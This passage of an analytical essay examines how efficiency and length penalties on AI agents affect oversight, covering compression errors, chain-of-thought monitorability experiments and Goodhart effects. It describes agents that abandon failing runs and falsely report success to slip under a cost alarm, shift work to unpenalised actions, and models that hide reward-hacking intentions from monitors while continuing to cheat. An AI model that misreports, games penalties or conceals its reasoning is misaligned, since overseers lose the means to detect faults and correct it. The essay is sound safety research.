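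The result is also consistent with AgentDiet's savings. Weinberger and Hozez's runs had between four and five turns, so fixed instructions made up most of what the agent read. In Xiao and colleagues' 40-step runs, tool results made up 30,400 of the 48,400 tokens in the final history, and the agent reread much of that text many times. Removing tool output should therefore save much more in long runs than in short ones.

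Compression can also cause errors. In one case, a shell command counted the lines of a search result that the compressor had already summarised, so the agent got a wrong number and no error message. In a separate test with 40 programming tasks, compression cut the cost by 59 percent, but the number of patches that could be applied fell from 27 to 15. The model had to quote the original code exactly to edit it, and the compressor had changed or dropped some of it.

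Weinberger and Hozez recommend judging methods by the cost of each success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number that succeeded. This prevents a method from looking efficient because its runs fail early. But a method that skips a check can still score better. In the invented example, the agent needs 20/0.80 = 25 steps per success without the check and 28/0.90 = about 31 with it. The measure ignores the harm done by a wrong cancellation. If the harm from each failure outweighs 80 extra steps, the check is worth running.

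### Shorter reasoning and oversight

An overseer may use an agent's written reasoning to find out why it acted as it did. Researchers call reasoning monitorable if a reader can use it to detect relevant facts about the model's behaviour. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes whether a person can follow the reasoning from whether it contains everything needed to reach the answer. A length penalty could harm both, for instance by encouraging the agent to use private shorthand or leave out important steps. The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns more generally that training can put pressure on the reasoning even when the reward does not depend on it directly.

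OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) found that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, according to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026). The latter paper reports a partial counterexample, in which DiffusionGemma reasoned at less length than the related model Gemma on every test, but monitors did about equally well with both. Penalising length therefore doesn't necessarily reduce monitorability, even if the two are correlated.

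Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested such penalties. They trained models on maths problems with the three methods above, then gave them medical questions with misleading remarks added, such as a claim that most of the doctor's colleagues favoured a particular wrong answer. A second model, the monitor, read only the reasoning and judged whether the remark had influenced the answer. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the monitor detects real influence and does not report influence where there was none.

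Most of the trained models lost 0.1 or less. With L1's tightest target, 512 tokens, all three models lost more than 0.2, and Qwen3-4B fell from 0.87 to 0.62. Qwen3-8B often stopped mentioning the remark, and the monitor classified 40 percent of its responses that gave the suggested answer as ignoring the remark, up from 6 percent before training. Qwen3-4B more often mentioned the remark but presented it as agreeing with a conclusion reached on medical grounds.

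The loss depended more on how much training had shortened a model's reasoning than on the reasoning's final length. Olmo3-7B under the tightest target produced longer reasoning than Qwen3-8B after ThinkPrune, but scored 0.49 compared with 0.83. An overseer therefore can't infer from a reasonable-looking length that training has left the reasoning intact.

In another test, models adjusted their advice to a user's known opinions. No trained model's score fell by more than 0.08, even with reasoning up to 70 percent shorter. One sentence may be enough to reveal that a user's politics affected the answer, and the shortened reasoning usually still contained that sentence.

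The penalties did more harm to consistency. Lewis-Lim and colleagues asked whether reading a model's reasoning on one case helped other models predict its answer on a similar case. With *a* for the predictors' accuracy, the measure is

gain = (*a* with reasoning − *a* without) / (1 − *a* without)

The gain fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings, mainly because the trained models gave different answers when asked the same question again. On one set of diabetes cases, Olmo3-7B gave its most common answer 99.4 percent of the time before training with L1's middle target and 83.5 percent afterwards, although it still named glucose as the main risk factor in its reasoning. This looks more like a malfunction than concealment, and the lower token count would not reveal it. The group length penalty, however, cut Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 65 percent and slightly improved the gain.

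Earlier experiments also disagree. Lewis-Lim and colleagues describe one by Kaufmann and colleagues, in which a length penalty reduced monitorability in toy tasks, and one by MacDermott and colleagues, in which a penalty on word count had no consistent effect. But models in the second experiment learned to reason about cheating in Chinese, possibly because this used fewer counted words. All this evidence concerns written answers. Lewis-Lim and colleagues did not test complex agent tasks, where a short remark about permission, like the one the agent made before spending a stranger's test currency, could be the most important sentence in the record.

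Training can also make reasoning easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that rewarding reasoning for preserving information about the output helped monitors predict safety-related behaviour on three benchmarks. A developer who wants shorter reasoning might combine this reward with one for brevity, though the two could conflict when an important detail takes many words to explain.

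### When economy becomes the target

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Agarwal and colleagues apply it to companies that reward engineers for using more tokens. They compare this to counting lines of code, which critics have long said invites padding. An efficiency penalty instead encourages agents to look economical.

Penalising agents for using too much can make a monitor much less effective. The earlier alarm, set at 1.75 times the median cost, catches about 65 percent of runs whose cost a fault has doubled. If training taught the agent to abandon those runs early and report success, so that they cost only 20 percent more than usual, the alarm would catch about 13 percent of them, although the agent would fail just as often. Developers would see lower bills and fewer alarms, as they would if training had fixed the fault.

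An agent can also shift its activity to something that isn't penalised. For example, it can put many actions into one script if the developer penalises each step, or read more and write less if the developer penalises generated tokens. Training rewards whatever lowers the penalty, so the agent can learn to do this without understanding that it is being monitored.

This danger applies to misalignment as well as malfunction. A penalty on total resource use helps by discouraging side projects that use a lot of resources, but it does little to deter misbehaviour that uses few, and it gives the agent another reason to exploit loopholes that save work. The closest experimental parallel penalised reasoning instead of resource use. Lewis-Lim and colleagues recount that when Baker and colleagues penalised models for reasoning openly about reward hacking, the models hid their intentions and continued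 to cheat. In these sources, no one trains an agent to use fewer resources and then measures how much worse a resource monitor performs.

### Can strict waste be cut safely?

Defenders of efficiency training can reply that these losses come from penalising all activity, and that strict waste, such as repeated text and duplicate look-ups, can be removed with little loss. The penalty formula partly supports them. Strict waste adds nothing to success, so even a very small penalty makes it lower the agent's reward. At 0.001 a step, the agent in the invented example would drop a duplicate look-up but keep its eight-step check, because the 2-point benefit that the grader detects exceeds the 0.8-point penalty. The difficulty is to set the penalty low enough that the agent keeps every useful check, including those whose benefit the grader barely detects.

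Zeng and colleagues' pruning experiments, described earlier, support the reply for software repair but are less reassuring for open-ended tasks. When the researchers pooled all turns from software repair, they detected a change in the agent's next action after deleting marked reasoning, but the change was only 1.8 percent as large as the ordinary variation between samples.

The savings may be small too. In Weinberger and Hozez's runs, generated output made up 10.4 percent of the bill, and another 8.7 percent could not be explained and probably included some hidden reasoning. Removing 41 percent of both, the share of reasoning that the judge cut in software repair, would save about 8 percent of the bill, plus something for not having to reread the removed text. This is a rough estimate, because the figures come from different models and tasks. Zeng and colleagues' online pruning probably would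 not itself have saved money, since a judge had to read every turn and the agent then had to write its action again.

A developer could instead train the agent on the judge's labels, as Zeng and colleagues propose. This would target waste more precisely than a penalty per token, but it would reward the agent for satisfying the judge. The judge tends to approve retries that look sensible one at a time, so the agent could learn to replace obvious repetition with varied but equally useless attempts.

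Some strict waste is also useful to an overseer. In the medical test, the monitor could detect the influence of a misleading remark because the model repeated the remark in its reasoning. In the test on users' opinions, even the shortest reasoning began by summarising the user's profile. A judge looking for text that repeats the context could mark both the remark and the summary as waste, and deleting them might not change the answer. The deletion tests measure only what the agent does next, so in that case they would count the cut as safe even though a reader would lose useful information.

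Removing such text after the agent has written it does less harm than training the agent not to write it. A harness that shortens the history can keep the original in a log for an overseer to read, but no log will contain text that the agent has learned to leave out.
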